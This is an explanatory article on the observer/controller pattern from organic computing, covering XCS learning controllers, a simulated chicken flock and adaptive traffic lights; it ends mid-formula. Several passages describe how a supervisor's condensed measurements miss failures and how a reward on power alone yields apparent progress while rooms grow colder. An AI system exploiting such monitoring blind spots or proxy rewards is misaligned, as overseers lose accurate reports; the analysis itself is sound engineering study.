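# The Observer/Controller Pattern for Supervising Systems That Learn Online

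## What the observer/controller pattern is and how its parts work

The observer/controller pattern is a way to build technical systems that adapt by themselves but stay within limits people choose. It adds an observer and a controller to a working system. The observer measures the system's behaviour and condenses the measurements into a few numbers. The controller compares those numbers with the users' goals and intervenes when the behaviour leaves the permitted range. The original papers call the working system the "system under observation and control"; a plainer name is "supervised system".

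Engineers in Germany developed the pattern from about 2004 as part of organic computing, a research programme that tried to give machines some of the robustness of living things. They started from the problem that a conventional control program covers only the situations its designer anticipated, while the number of possible situations grows very fast as components are added. Ten components with four settings each already have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint configurations. In *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (2006), Richter, Mnif and colleagues concluded that nobody can explicitly design the behaviour of such components for every situation, and that designers must leave them some freedom to organise themselves.

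When components organise themselves, sensible local behaviour can add up to a result nobody wants. *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures* (Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer, 2008) describes a simulated road crossing without traffic lights. Every car follows a simple rule of driving forward, overtaking anything in its way and never colliding. Although no car breaks the rule, cars from the west and south block each other in the middle, and in the worst case the jam lasts for the whole simulation. The observer/controller pattern lets components organise themselves but keeps a way to intervene from outside when this happens, which its designers call "controlled self-organisation".

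The name "organic computing" dates from a workshop of German computer engineers in November 2002, according to *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* (Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer, 2017). Christian Müller-Schloer of the University of Hanover proposed the observer/controller idea in a 2004 conference paper on whether engineers can control emergent behaviour. A year later, *An Observer/Controller Architecture for Adaptive Reconfigurable Stacks* (Schöler and Müller-Schloer, 2005) compared the idea with a working design for network software that can be rearranged while it runs, in which monitoring agents observe the system and a reconfiguration manager changes it. A 2006 paper by Richter, Mnif and colleagues described a generic version for any technical system. The German Research Foundation funded the wider organic computing programme from 2005 to 2011. *Controlled Self-Organisation Using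 Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009), a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, is the fullest early account. It describes each component and adds a controller that learns.

### The observer: from raw data to a situation description

Suppose a building has forty rooms, each with an electric heater and its own thermostat. Each thermostat works well on its own, but on a cold morning most of the heaters may start together and overload the building's power connection. The heaters and thermostats are the supervised system, and an observer/controller has to keep the rooms warm without overloading the connection.

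The observer's monitor first samples the heaters and sensors at regular intervals, collecting data on single components (the temperature in room 12) and on the system as a whole (total power draw). The observer logs these measurements to a file each time so that later steps can look for patterns over time. A pre-processor then selects the relevant data and derives quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as how fast a room is cooling, which it computes from two successive temperatures.

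The data analyser turns the prepared data into indicators for the whole system. Richter treats it as a toolbox that may hold ordinary statistics, clustering methods, or a measure of how ordered the components are. In the building, a useful indicator would be the share of heaters that switched on within the same minute.

A predictor estimates where the indicators are heading, so the controller can act early and prevent a state that it could otherwise only repair. A forecast can also be worse than none, and Richter gives two trivial forecasts as baselines: the next value will equal the last value, or the next change will equal the last change. A more complex predictor should at least be more accurate than both.

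Finally, the aggregator gathers the results, smooths out noise and passes the controller a short list of current and earlier values, called the situation description. For the building, it might include a mean temperature of 19.2 °C, falling by 0.3 degrees an hour; 31 of 40 heaters running; and a predicted power draw in ten minutes of 95 per cent of the limit.

Large systems lack the sensors, bandwidth, processing power and energy to measure everything all the time. The observer therefore follows an observation model, which specifies which data to sample, how often, and which analysis and prediction tools to use. The controller can change this model during operation, for instance to sample the power draw every second once it nears the limit. This saves resources, but the controller's earlier choices about what to measure affect the data it has for its next decision. If it has turned a measurement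 off, it will miss any problem that shows only in that measurement.

### The controller: choosing, judging and creating rules

The controller holds a set of rules. Each rule has a condition C, which describes a kind of situation, an action A, and a score F for how well the action has worked in that kind of situation. When the controller receives a description of a situation, it finds the rules whose conditions match and carries out the action with the best score. The system can respond quickly because this step involves no learning.

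To learn from an action, the controller waits a fixed time Δt, then reads the new situation description, compares it with the goal and adjusts the rule's score. It waits because actions take time to work; a heater, for example, needs perhaps half an hour to warm a room. A controller that evaluated the result after one minute would rate the action useless and keep adding heat until the room was far too hot. Richter introduces the waiting time to prevent this kind of overcontrol.

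A long wait also has drawbacks, because the controller collects fewer judgements per day and more events unrelated to its action can happen in the meantime. If the sun comes out during the half hour, the controller credits the heating rule with the sun's warmth. In *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (2015), Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer list delayed effects and observations that cannot be traced to any particular action among the basic difficulties of connected systems.

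Level 1 of the controller chooses among known rules and updates their scores. Level 2 creates rules when no existing rule fits a new situation or when the existing rules do badly. It can look for a suitable action among those the controller already has, or generate a new one, for example with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and recombines existing solutions and keeps the better ones. Ideally, it tests each candidate in a simulation of the supervised system and passes only successful ones to level 1.

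Levels 1 and 2 are kept separate for safety. A learner that tries out ideas in the real system can damage it, and Richter points out that a bad enough trial can make the system fail permanently. Trying ideas in a simulation avoids this damage, but simulation is slow, and many of these systems have to respond within a fixed time. *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (Gill, 2018) describes the usual compromise, in which level 1 picks the most promising existing rule for a similar situation while level 2 searches for something better.

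So the safety of a new rule depends on the simulation. Every simulation leaves things out, and the best action in the model may not be the best one in the building. Richter expects level 1 to make small corrections from real experience, and says that the model itself needs updating once it differs too much from reality. Until somebody notices the difference, level 2 keeps approving rules using a model that no longer matches the system.

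### XCS, the learner inside many of these controllers

The pattern does not prescribe a learning method, so neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and other forms of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) would all fit. Many organic computing projects chose a learning classifier system, which keeps a population of if-then rules, scores them by reward and breeds new ones. The most common variant is XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. Its rules are short enough for a person to read, which Richter considers one of its main advantages for systems that people have to trust.

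A rule's condition in the simplest version is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # accepts either digit. The condition 001# therefore fits the situations 0010 and 0011. Each rule also has a prediction p, the reward it expects if the controller takes its action, and a fitness F, which reflects how accurate that prediction has been. Richter reproduces a standard example from Wilson with six rules. When the situation 0011 arrives, four of them match:

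| Condition | Action | Predicted reward p | Fitness F |
|---|---|---|---|
| #011 | 01 | 43 | 99 |
| 001# | 01 | 27 | 3 |
| #0#1 | 11 | 18 | 92 |
| #0## | 11 | 14 | 52 |

The rules propose two actions. XCS compares them by averaging the predictions for each action, weighted by the rules' fitness. Action 01 gets (43 × 99 + 27 × 3) / (99 + 3), which is 42.5. Action 11 gets (18 × 92 + 14 × 52) / (92 + 52), which is 16.6. The controller carries out action 01.

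A reward R then comes back from the environment, and each rule that proposed the action moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

p ← p + β(R − p)

The learning rate β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.2 and a reward of 50, the first rule's prediction rises from 43 to 43 + 0.2 × 7 = 44.4, and the second rule's from 27 to 27 + 0.2 × 23 = 31.6. When the reward arrives only after a series of actions, XCS adds to R a discounted share of the best prediction for the next situation, so that early actions also get credit.

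The same formula shows how slowly a controller can stop choosing an action that no longer works well. Suppose conditions change and action 01 now earns only 10. The first prediction drops from 43 to 36.4, then to 31.1. If fitness values stay fixed and action 11 keeps its average of 16.6, XCS switches only after eight poor results in a row. With a waiting time of half an hour, the controller would use the wrong action for four hours. A larger β would shorten the delay, but single unusual results would then affect the controller's choices more.

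Unlike earlier systems of its kind, XCS bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts the reward, not on how large the reward is. A rule that earns 100 half the time and 0 the other half has a decent average of 50, but its condition probably covers two situations that need different actions. A rule that reliably predicts 0 is more useful because it helps the controller avoid a mistake. XCS tracks each rule's typical error, converts it into an accuracy and compares that with the accuracy of other rules that propose the same action.

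XCS creates new rules in two ways. The first, "covering", happens when no rule matches the current situation. If 0100 arrived in Wilson's example, none of the six rules would match, so XCS would create one that does, such as 01#0, and give it a random action. The second is a genetic step that runs from time to time. XCS picks two rules from those that proposed the last action, favoring fitter ones, and copies them. It may then swap parts of the copies' conditions and change a few symbols at random. Crossing #011 with 001# after the second symbol gives #01# and 0011, one broader than its parents and one narrower. The population has a maximum size, so XCS deletes weak rules to make room for new ones.

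Plain XCS thus creates rules while the real system is running, and covering can send a random action straight to that system. This may be harmless in a simulated maze, but it clearly isn't in a power network. The two-level design therefore gives XCS a simulation to test an action before it reaches the real system.

The other weakness is slow learning. Four binary inputs and four actions make 64 combinations of situation and action, and twenty inputs with the same four actions make more than four million. General conditions with many # symbols help, but Richter still calls slow learning in complex tasks the method's chief drawback and devotes much of his thesis to ways around it.

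### Three ways to intervene, and the limits that trigger them

The controller can intervene in the supervised system in three ways. It can alter the local rules by which components act, for example by telling some thermostats to start ten minutes later. It can alter the structure, meaning the number of components or the links between them. If neighbouring heaters exchange data and take turns, changing which heaters count as neighbours will change the heating pattern of the whole building. Or it can alter the environment, for example by lowering the blinds in sunny rooms, and let the components react. Richter cautions that changing the environment works only if the components can sense the change, and that it is often unclear where the supervised system stops and its environment begins.

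Whichever route it takes, the controller should act only when necessary and with as little force as possible. The designers wanted to guide a self-organising system, and stopping or resetting it would defeat that purpose. Gill lists three conditions that the supervised system must also meet: its behaviour and surroundings must be observable, its performance must be measurable against the user's goal, and it must have some settings that can change while it runs.

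Organic computing defines when intervention is "necessary" by sorting the system's possible states into nested sets. The target space contains the states that users want. The acceptance space also includes the states they tolerate. The survival space includes every state from which the controller can still bring the system back to an acceptable one.

For one room in the building, the target space might run from 20 to 22 °C and the acceptance space from 18 to 24 °C. The survival space might run from 5 to 35 °C, since below 5 °C the water pipes could freeze and burst, which the controller can't repair by changing the thermostat. The controller does nothing at 21 °C, but it has to act at 12 °C. If the heater warms the room by 1.5 °C an hour, the temperature will be back in the acceptance space after four hours.

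These boundaries also limit how many actions the controller can try while it learns. A room at 19 °C that loses half a degree an hour will leave the acceptance space in two hours. If the controller waits 45 minutes before it judges each action, it can try two and see their results in that time, but the result of a third would come too late. A controller that learns by trial therefore needs either a wide margin or good rules from the start.

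Tomforde and colleagues define the programme's aim in similar terms. They expect organic systems to return faster to a corridor of acceptable performance after a disturbance, but they reject the idea that these systems generally outperform conventional ones.

Even when the users' limits are precise, the controller can miss a violation, because the limits apply to the real state of the system and the controller receives only the situation description. For example, if 39 rooms are at 21.2 °C and one is at 13.2 °C, the mean is exactly 21 °C, and a controller that receives only the mean will not detect the cold room.

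### What happens when the supervisor is switched off

The supervised system must keep working even if the observer and controller stop. Richter makes this a basic principle of the design, and accepts that the system will then work less well. In the building, the thermostats would keep regulating their rooms without coordination. Kantert and colleagues say this makes the system more robust, because a crash in the supervisor cannot bring the whole system down.

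The principle protects only availability. At the simulated crossing, every car works without a supervisor, but the crossing still jams. If a system stays within the acceptance space without its supervisor, the supervisor only improves performance, and an operator can switch it off at any time. If the system drifts out of that space, losing the supervisor is dangerous, so the supervisor needs the same backup and fault detection as other safety devices.

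When a controller has learned something harmful, the simplest remedy is to switch it off. This works only if the supervised system then returns to reasonable settings. For example, if the controller changed thermostat rules just before it stopped, those changes could stay in force. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which settings apply once the controller is off, and test the system in that condition.

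### How the pattern compares with IBM's loop and with feedback control

IBM's autonomic computing initiative produced a closely related design in the same years. Its loop has four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Software called an "autonomic manager" runs the loop to manage a server or database, using a shared store of knowledge, and higher managers can direct lower ones. The first two steps correspond roughly to the observer and the last two to the controller. Richter, one of the observer/controller pattern's developers, credits the IBM loop as an inspiration. In his 2009 comparison, the two differ mainly in use and emphasis. IBM wanted data centres to run with little human involvement, whereas organic computing dealt with technical devices of all kinds and treated interaction with people as essential. He also argues that IBM's design puts less weight on learning at every level.

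Classical feedback control is much older than the observer/controller pattern. Kantert and colleagues compare the two using a thermostat, which measures the temperature, checks it against the desired value and switches the heater. A thermostat therefore already contains a small observer and controller. In the organic version, the ordinary loop stays in place, and the observer and controller form a second loop above it.

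More advanced control methods come closer still. Adaptive control adjusts its own parameters as conditions change, for instance as an aircraft burns fuel and grows lighter. Model predictive control, common in chemical plants and oil refineries, uses a model of the process to calculate the best next moves. Richter compares it to a controller that has only level 2, which plans with a model and keeps the model up to date but has no store of scored rules for responding quickly.

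The important difference is that a control engineer starts from a mathematical model and can often prove that the loop will be stable, at least for linear systems. An organic system can learn its responses without such a model, but Kantert and colleagues acknowledge that it has no specific control law and that nobody can prove it will behave well. They add that such systems work well in changing environments, but this claim rests on experience and holds only for conditions like those already tried.

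They also explain why classical control often can't be used. It assumes that the best setting is fixed or changes slowly. When many adaptive systems share an environment, each one's adjustment changes the best setting for itself and the others, and the whole group can become unstable. Their example is automated stock trading.

### One supervisor or many

The pattern comes in several forms. In central supervision, one observer and one controller serve the whole system. In distributed supervision, every component has its own observer/controller pair. Multi-level supervision combines the two, with local pairs at the bottom and one or more pairs above them.

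Cakar and colleagues built a distributed and a central version for their crossing. In the distributed version, each car's observer lists the positions and waiting times of adjacent cars. Its controller then orders the car to stop or go, so that cars that have waited longer go first. The central version adds up the waiting times in each of the two traffic streams and gives priority to the stream with the larger total.

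The central controller works with whole streams of traffic because directing every car would exhaust its computing power and memory as traffic grew. A designer can avoid this by distributing the supervision among local observer/controller pairs or by letting the central controller deal with groups of cars. Local pairs cannot detect a jam forming elsewhere, and a central controller that deals with groups does not distinguish between individual cars. In measured comparisons, no design has performed best under all conditions.

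In the multi-level form, the system supervised at the upper levels consists of subsystems with their own observers and controllers. Goals become more abstract towards the top. Richter likens this form to a company whose top managers leave small decisions to others.

### Who supervises the learner

In much of the original work, the controller is the part that learns. Richter states that the components in his main test cases do not adapt and that learning takes place above them. The pattern is meant for supervising adaptive systems, but it was tested largely with a learning controller supervising a fixed system. In principle, the supervised system can also learn, either alone or together with the controller. Where the risk lies in an application depends on which part learns and what checks that part.

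If only the supervised system learns, the controller can be simple and fixed, and engineers can examine it before use, but learning may lead the system into situations for which the controller has no rule. If only the controller learns, the supervised components are predictable, but the controller, which has the power to intervene, changes. The founders were aware of the hazard. In *Organic Computing*, Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004) began their discussion of the potentially serious drawbacks of organic computers with learning systems.

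If the controller and the supervised system both learn, the controller's experience also goes out of date. With β = 0.2, an old prediction keeps about 11 per cent of its weight after ten further updates, so rules in daily use will follow a changing system fairly well. But a rule for a rare emergency may go a year without an update, and when the emergency comes, the controller will rely on a score based on how the system behaved a year ago.

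A learning controller can be checked in several ways. Level 2 can test its proposals in simulation. Designers can set fixed limits on what it may do. A higher observer/controller can supervise it as part of its own system, though that observer/controller then needs checking too. People can read its rules if there are not too many. Richter insists that the chain of supervision ends with a person and that developers must always be able to guarantee ultimate human control.

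People also set the goal, and neither level of the controller checks whether it is a good one. If the building's owner rewards only low power use, XCS will learn to leave the heaters off. If the observer also reports only power, the situation description will show steady improvement while the rooms get colder.

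## A simulated flock: learning when to intervene

Hens that live close together sometimes peck an injured bird to death, which can kill up to half of a farm's animals. Richter's 2009 thesis uses a simulation of this behaviour as its main test case. The supervised system is a flock of 40 simulated chickens that follow fixed rules. A central observer/controller monitors the flock and can scatter it with noise, but the noise also harms the birds. Only the controller learns, and it has to find out when noise will save more chickens than it kills.

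The simulation began as a joint project of the University of Hanover and the city's veterinary university. It showed that a few simple rules for each bird can reproduce the crowding that occurs on farms. Mnif, Richter and colleagues applied the observer/controller pattern to a self-organising swarm in *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms* (2007), and Richter cites the paper as evidence that even a fixed noise signal reduces deaths. He adds learning in his thesis, where he concedes that the chickens have no technical use and treats them as a stand-in for groups of simple robots.

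### How a simulated chicken dies

The cage is a grid of 30 × 30 fields with four feeding troughs, which only serve as obstacles. At each step a chicken moves to a neighbouring field, stays where it is or pecks. A healthy chicken wanders at random until it notices a wounded one within 15 fields, or another chicken that is already chasing one. It then joins the chase. The wounded chicken tries to get away. It loses one point of energy with each peck and regains one in each step without a peck. When its energy reaches zero it dies, the crowd breaks up, and the program adds a new chicken to keep the total at 40.

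Newly wounded chickens have 70 to 80 energy points out of 100. A chicken with 75 points needs 25 steps without being pecked to recover fully. If attackers surround it on all eight sides and each pecks once per step, it dies in the tenth step.

The controller sets the noise's duration and volume. Louder noise covers a larger area around the flock's average position. Chickens inside the area run out of it as fast as they can, and for five steps afterwards they ignore wounded birds. A five-step noise therefore gives a wounded chicken roughly ten steps of relief, so the controller often needs several noises to save one bird. Success also depends on chance, since the attackers may run in the same direction as their victim and attack again once they have calmed down. The noise drains energy from every chicken in the area, and can kill them if it is too loud or lasts too long.

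This intervention works through the environment. Richter ruled out changing the rules that the simulated chickens follow, because nobody can reprogram a real chicken. He also considered screens, extra troughs, food and bright light.

### Measuring a crowd

The observer receives only what a camera above the cage could record: each chicken's x and y coordinates, its heading, and the number of deaths. It has no data on how much energy a chicken has left. It uses the positions and headings to compute three measures of how ordered the flock is. These are based on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how evenly things are spread over their possible values.

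To compute the number for x, the observer counts the chickens in each column of the grid and divides by the size of the flock, which gives a share p for every column. The entropy is

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

H is greatest when all columns hold the same share, and it is zero when all the chickens stand in one column. Since a crowd should produce a high number, Richter subtracts H from its maximum and divides by that maximum:

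e = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

He calls the result "relative emergence"; "order value" is plainer. It runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single column.

Richter works through an example with five chickens on a 3 × 3 grid. One chicken stands in the left column, three in the middle and one on the right, so the shares are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The entropy is 0.4644 + 0.4422 + 0.4644 = 1.3710. With three columns, the maximum is log₂ 3 = 1.5850, so the order value is 0.2140 / 1.5850, or about 0.135. (Richter gets 0.136 because he rounds the entropy first.) The rows also hold one, three and one chickens, so the order value for y is the same.

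In a sample run without control, the order value for x rose from about 0.25 to 0.6 or higher as the chickens closed in on a victim, and fell again after it died. The value can serve as a warning because it rises before the death. The situation description consists of the three order values, the average position of the flock and the number of deaths.

### Different flocks with the same value

The order value depends on how many chickens share a column, but not on which columns they are. In the small example, the five chickens could form a plus sign in the middle of the grid, a T against any of its four sides or an L in any of its four corners. All nine arrangements give 0.135 for both x and y.

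On the full grid the confusion can be much worse. If all 40 chickens crowd into a block five columns wide and eight rows high, the order values are 0.53 for x and 0.39 for y. If the same five columns are spread six fields apart and the eight rows four fields apart, the chickens stand in a regular pattern across the whole cage. Both values stay the same, although no chicken has a neighbour within three fields. A controller that receives only these numbers cannot tell a dangerous crowd from a harmless pattern.

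Richter acknowledges the ambiguity but argues that it hardly matters in practice. Wounded chickens attract the others, and chickens chasing one do not line up in regular patterns across the cage, so he takes high order values to mean that there is a crowd. This defence is reasonable as long as the chickens follow fixed rules. If they could learn, they might develop formations that the observer has never had to distinguish, and the observer could not detect the change from the order values.

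Richter also tested a simpler measure, which divides the cage into nine squares of 10 × 10 fields and takes the density of chickens in the fullest one. The controller places the noise at the centre of the crowd in that square. XCS did better at first with this density measure, but had fewer deaths by the end with the order values. The number of interventions was similar. Richter concludes that his objections to the order value may be only theoretical.

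The comparison only partly supports him, because it changes both what the observer measures and where the noise goes. With the order values, the noise starts from the average position of the whole flock. If 30 chickens crowd around column 5 and ten others are near column 25, the average is column 10, five columns away from the attack. The density measure avoids this error, but its count depends on how the chickens line up with the grid. A block of 36 chickens counts as 36 if it lies inside one square, but as only nine if it is centered on the corner where four squares meet.

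Neither measure includes the chickens' energy, so a crowd of healthy birds can have the same order values as a crowd of weakened ones. A noise that is harmless to the healthy birds may kill the weakened ones.

### Intervening late can be worse than doing nothing

Before letting the controller learn, Richter tested 648 fixed rules. Under each rule, the controller makes noise when the order values for x and y both reach their thresholds, or when the value for the headings reaches 0.3. The rules differ in the x and y thresholds, in the duration of the noise (5, 10 or 15 steps) and in its intensity (0 to 50). Richter ran each rule for 10,000 steps with 20 different random seeds and averaged the number of deaths.

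Without control, 336 chickens died in 10,000 steps. With the best rule, which reacts when x and y both reach 0.2 and makes noise of intensity 50 for five steps, only 91 died. The following table gives the average deaths for five-step noise with the y threshold at 0.2:

| Threshold for x | Intensity 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 336 | 266 | 179 | 173 | 108 | 114 |
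| 0.2 | 336 | 264 | 177 | 169 | 117 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 336 | 267 | 169 | 229 | 240 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 336 | 299 | 223 | 316 | 333 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 336 | 310 | 241 | 354 | 352 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 336 | 310 | 241 | 346 | 355 | 351 |

Loud noise works well if it comes early. If the controller waits until x reaches 0.3 instead of 0.2, deaths at intensity 50 rise from 91 to 215. If it waits until 0.6 and uses intensity 40, then 355 chickens die, 19 more than if it did nothing. When the controller reacts late, the best choice is a moderate intensity of 20, which still saves about 95 chickens.

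A likely explanation is that each field of the grid holds only one chicken. When noise hits a tight crowd, the birds at the edge escape at once, but those in the middle keep losing energy to the noise while they wait for free space. Noise that comes early hits a group that is still loose and can scatter quickly.

The value of an action therefore depends on the crowd. Noise of intensity 40 is among the best responses to a crowd that is just forming but among the worst to a dense one. A rule with a single threshold and a single noise cannot adjust to this difference, but a learning controller could choose a different noise for each kind of crowd.

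### Learning from scratch

Richter then gave the controller an XCS that started without any rules. Each rule's condition consists of three ranges, one for each order value. For example, one rule from a trained population adds noise of intensity 20 for seven steps when x and y are both between 0.28 and 0.38 and the heading value is between 0.77 and 0.87. XCS could choose among 15 actions, each combining a duration of 5 to 9 steps with an intensity of 0, 10 or 20. At intensity 0, the controller adds no noise for that time.

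After every action, the controller receives a reward of 40 points minus 10 for each chicken that died during the action, but never less than zero. Richter treats each action as a separate problem with an immediate reward. He tried other reward formulas, including one that rewards a fall in the order values. The differences were small, but the formula based on deaths did best when there were many actions to choose from.

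In 10,000 steps with XCS, an average of 160 chickens died. This is less than half the number without control, but far more than the 91 under the best fixed rule. However, that rule uses noise of intensity 50, which XCS was not allowed to make. The best fixed rule that uses only noise from the XCS set has a duration of 5 and an intensity of 20, and 166 chickens died under it. Richter therefore uses this rule for the comparison over longer periods:

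| Average deaths after | No control | Best fixed rule with the restricted noise | XCS from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 31 | 17 | 23 |
| 10,000 steps | 336 | 166 | 160 |
| 100,000 steps | 3,323 | 1,755 | 1,348 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 32,692 | 17,676 | 12,210 |

XCS starts out worse than the fixed rule because it has to try actions before it knows what they do. It falls behind by about six or seven chickens in the first 2,500 steps and overtakes the rule somewhere between step 5,000 and step 7,500. Over a million steps, it saves almost 5,500 more chickens than the rule. XCS loses few extra chickens while learning here, but only because the worst action the controller can choose is nine steps of moderate noise, and even an untrained XCS loses fewer chickens than no control.

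The early figures deserve some caution. Richter reports a standard error of 0.00 for both controllers after 1,000 steps, which means all 20 runs had the same number of deaths by then. That would be surprising if different seeds had produced different starting positions and movements.

The results show less clearly how XCS compares with the best rule overall. At a steady 91 deaths per 10,000 steps, that rule would lose about 9,100 chickens in a million steps, about 3,000 fewer than XCS. But Richter had XCS alternate between the best action it knew and randomly chosen ones for the whole million steps. Some of its 12,210 deaths therefore came from these random trials, and an operator who switched them off after training would probably lose fewer birds.

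Finding the best fixed rule also took a lot of computation. Running 648 rules for 10,000 steps with 20 seeds takes almost 130 million simulated steps. Richter argues that designers of real systems rarely have time for such a search, and that their systems have to cope with changing conditions. But his experiment didn't test changing conditions. The chickens behaved the same way throughout, which is the condition under which a fixed rule does best. He leaves a more telling test to future work, in which a faulty noise emitter produces a shorter, quieter noise than the controller ordered. A learner might find a better setting for the faulty emitter, while a fixed rule would not adjust.

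### More interventions, and no convergence with more actions

Richter found that XCS intervened more than twice as often as the fixed rule, starting at 158 interventions per 1,000 steps and ending at 140. This fits poorly with the aim of intervening as little as possible, which he himself defends. To the objection that a very simple controller could just make noise whenever a crowd forms, he answers that noise harms the chickens, since frightened chickens grow more slowly and cannot eat. But the reward does not penalize noise. As long as no chicken dies, XCS receives 40 points whether it makes noise or stays silent.

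The count probably exaggerates the difference. XCS chooses a new action as soon as the last one ends, and Richter calculates that an average duration of seven steps gives 142,857 actions in a million steps. That is about 143 per 1,000, almost exactly the number of interventions he reports. The figure therefore seems to include actions in which the controller stayed silent. If it does, the fall from 158 to 140 shows only that XCS came to choose longer actions, not how much noise the chickens heard.

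Richter also restricted XCS to 15 actions because it failed to learn with much larger sets. He first gave it all 90 combinations of 15 durations and six intensities, and it made no progress in a million steps. When he tried smaller sets, the death rate fell over time with up to 39 actions, but with 45 or more it stayed flat and in some runs rose. Doubling the maximum population from 2,500 to 5,000 rules did not help. Longer runs were impractical because some runs already took more than a day of computing.

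Richter attributes the failure to the size of the search, but every set with more than 39 actions also includes noise louder than the intensities of 0, 10 and 20 used in the smaller sets. As the fixed rules showed, loud noise at the wrong moment kills many chickens, and a learner that keeps trying random actions will keep making that mistake. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having more actions from the effect of having more dangerous ones.

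Even the successful version could hold up to 2,500 rules, too many for a person to check, which weakens the case for XCS as a learner that people can inspect.

To speed up learning, Richter split the task among several XCS learners that work in parallel. When one chose the duration and another the intensity, learning was slower at first, because the right duration depends on the intensity. Two other versions reduced deaths faster than a single XCS. In one, three learners each received one order value and proposed both a duration and an intensity, and the controller averaged their proposals. In the other, three learners each decided only whether noise was necessary, and a fourth turned their votes into a duration and an intensity. Both versions need a designer who already knows which parts of the problem can be separated.

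### What the preset thresholds contribute

In another version, XCS acts only when the order values exceed thresholds set by the designer. Below them, the controller neither acts nor learns. With thresholds of 0.1 for x and y and 0.3 for the headings, about 81 chickens died in 10,000 steps, half as many as when XCS learned from scratch. This was the best result of any controller over this period, although the noise was no louder than 20.

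| Controller | Noise it can make | Reward | Deaths in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 336 |
| Best fixed rule with restricted noise | duration 5, intensity 20 | none | 166 |
| XCS from scratch | durations 5–9, intensities 0–20 | 40, minus 10 per death | 160 |
| Best fixed rule overall | duration 5, intensity 50 | none | 91 |
| XCS above preset thresholds | durations 5–9, intensities 0–20 | quiet time until the next alarm, minus 5 per death | 81 |

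Richter credits the designer's prior knowledge, which means XCS does not have to learn about harmless situations. He adds that this makes the comparison with XCS learning from scratch not quite fair, since finding good thresholds takes many trial runs.

His own figures suggest instead that low thresholds helped by letting the controller act early. In the sample run without control, the order value for x was already about 0.25 before a crowd formed. Even 40 chickens scattered at random over 30 columns would average about 0.12, because some columns hold several birds by chance and others hold none. Thresholds of 0.1 therefore exclude very little, and the controller was probably free to act most of the time. Stricter thresholds would exclude more of the harmless situations, but they gave worse results, with about 101 deaths when x and y were both set to 0.2 and 140 when both were set to 0.3.

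The two versions of XCS also learn from different rewards, and this may explain much of the gap. XCS from scratch loses points only for deaths that occur during the action. The longest action lasts nine steps, and a wounded chicken with 75 energy points survives nine steps even with attackers on all sides. If the controller makes no noise at the start of an attack, the bird usually dies during a later action, and the penalty goes to that action instead. The version with thresholds counts deaths up to the start of the next action and rewards the quiet time after the noise, so it favours actions whose effects last. Richter could have separated the two explanations by running both versions with the same reward, but he considered the second reward unsuitable for a controller without thresholds.

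### Testing new rules in a copy of the cage

In the chicken experiment, level 2 tested new rules in a simulation that was an exact copy of the cage. Whenever the order values matched no known rule, the real flock paused, and level 2 tried each of the 15 actions once on a copy of the current situation. It counted the deaths and converted the count into the new rule's starting prediction. Without level 2, every new rule starts with the same low prediction of 10.

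These were ideal conditions, since no real system has a perfect model of itself or can pause its environment while it computes. Even so, level 2 made almost no difference. It saved one or two chickens per 1,000 steps at the beginning and at the end, and it didn't reduce the number of interventions. Richter writes that the approach "does not perform as well as expected".

He offers several reasons. The copy includes the hidden energy of every chicken, so the test result is correct for that moment. But XCS stores the result under the three order values alone, and the next flock with the same values may be much weaker or stronger. A single test is therefore a poor guide, even when the simulation is exact. The test's effect also fades quickly, because real experience soon outweighs the starting prediction. Finally, a test can only end with a whole number of deaths, usually none, one or two, so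 many of the 15 actions get the same score and the controller still has to choose among them at random.

Repeating each test with different energy levels would address part of the problem but take more computing time. The experiment also did little to test level 2's main advantage, which is keeping dangerous trials away from the real system. XCS could still try random actions on the real flock, and none of the 15 was especially dangerous. For comparison, Richter describes a traffic controller that moves the whole search for new rules into a simulator.

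### When the members of the group learn

Richter proposed giving each chicken its own XCS but did not try it. His thesis reports on two related student projects in which the members of a group learned. In one, cleaning robots used neural networks to learn where to search for dirt, and marked the fields they had cleaned so that other robots could react to the marks. Each robot's learning changed the conditions for the others, and the method handled this poorly. In the other, several rovers, each with its own XCS, had to keep a moving target in view. The standard forms of XCS failed. A modified version looked more promising. It stored past actions and rewarded them later, according to how well neighbouring rovers worked together.

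## City traffic lights: testing new rules in simulation first

Organic traffic control applies the observer/controller pattern to traffic lights. Fabian Rochner, Holger Prothmann, Sven Tomforde, Jürgen Branke, Christian Müller-Schloer, Hartmut Schmeck and other computer scientists in Karlsruhe and Hanover developed it within the organic computing programme. The supervised system is the ordinary controller that runs the lights at a junction. Above it, an observer counts vehicles and a second controller changes how long the lights stay green. Only the second controller learns. Random trials on a real street would cause long queues, so this controller first searches for new settings in a simulation. *Organic Traffic Control*, Prothmann's doctoral thesis (Karlsruhe, 2011), describes the design in full.

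Many junctions switch between a few signal plans according to the time of day. Engineers derive these plans from past traffic counts and have to review them as traffic changes. A timetable also can't cover unusual days. When Germany played England in the football World Cup on 27 June 2010, traffic fell sharply on the Südtangente, a main road in Karlsruhe. Strikes, accidents and concerts also disrupt traffic. Prothmann therefore wanted junctions to generate their own plans during operation.

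### The timings that learning cannot change

A junction's lights work in phases. During each phase, one set of traffic movements has a green light. A transition between phases gives the last vehicles and pedestrians time to clear the junction. One run through all the phases is a cycle.

In Prothmann's experiments, the learning layer changes only the length of the cycle and the duration of each phase. A traffic engineer fixes the order of the phases, the transitions and a minimum duration for every phase. The search for new plans respects these limits because of the way it represents a plan. It uses one number for the cycle length and a weight x for each phase, and calculates the duration d of phase i as

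dᵢ = mᵢ + (xᵢ / Σx) · (C − T − Σm)

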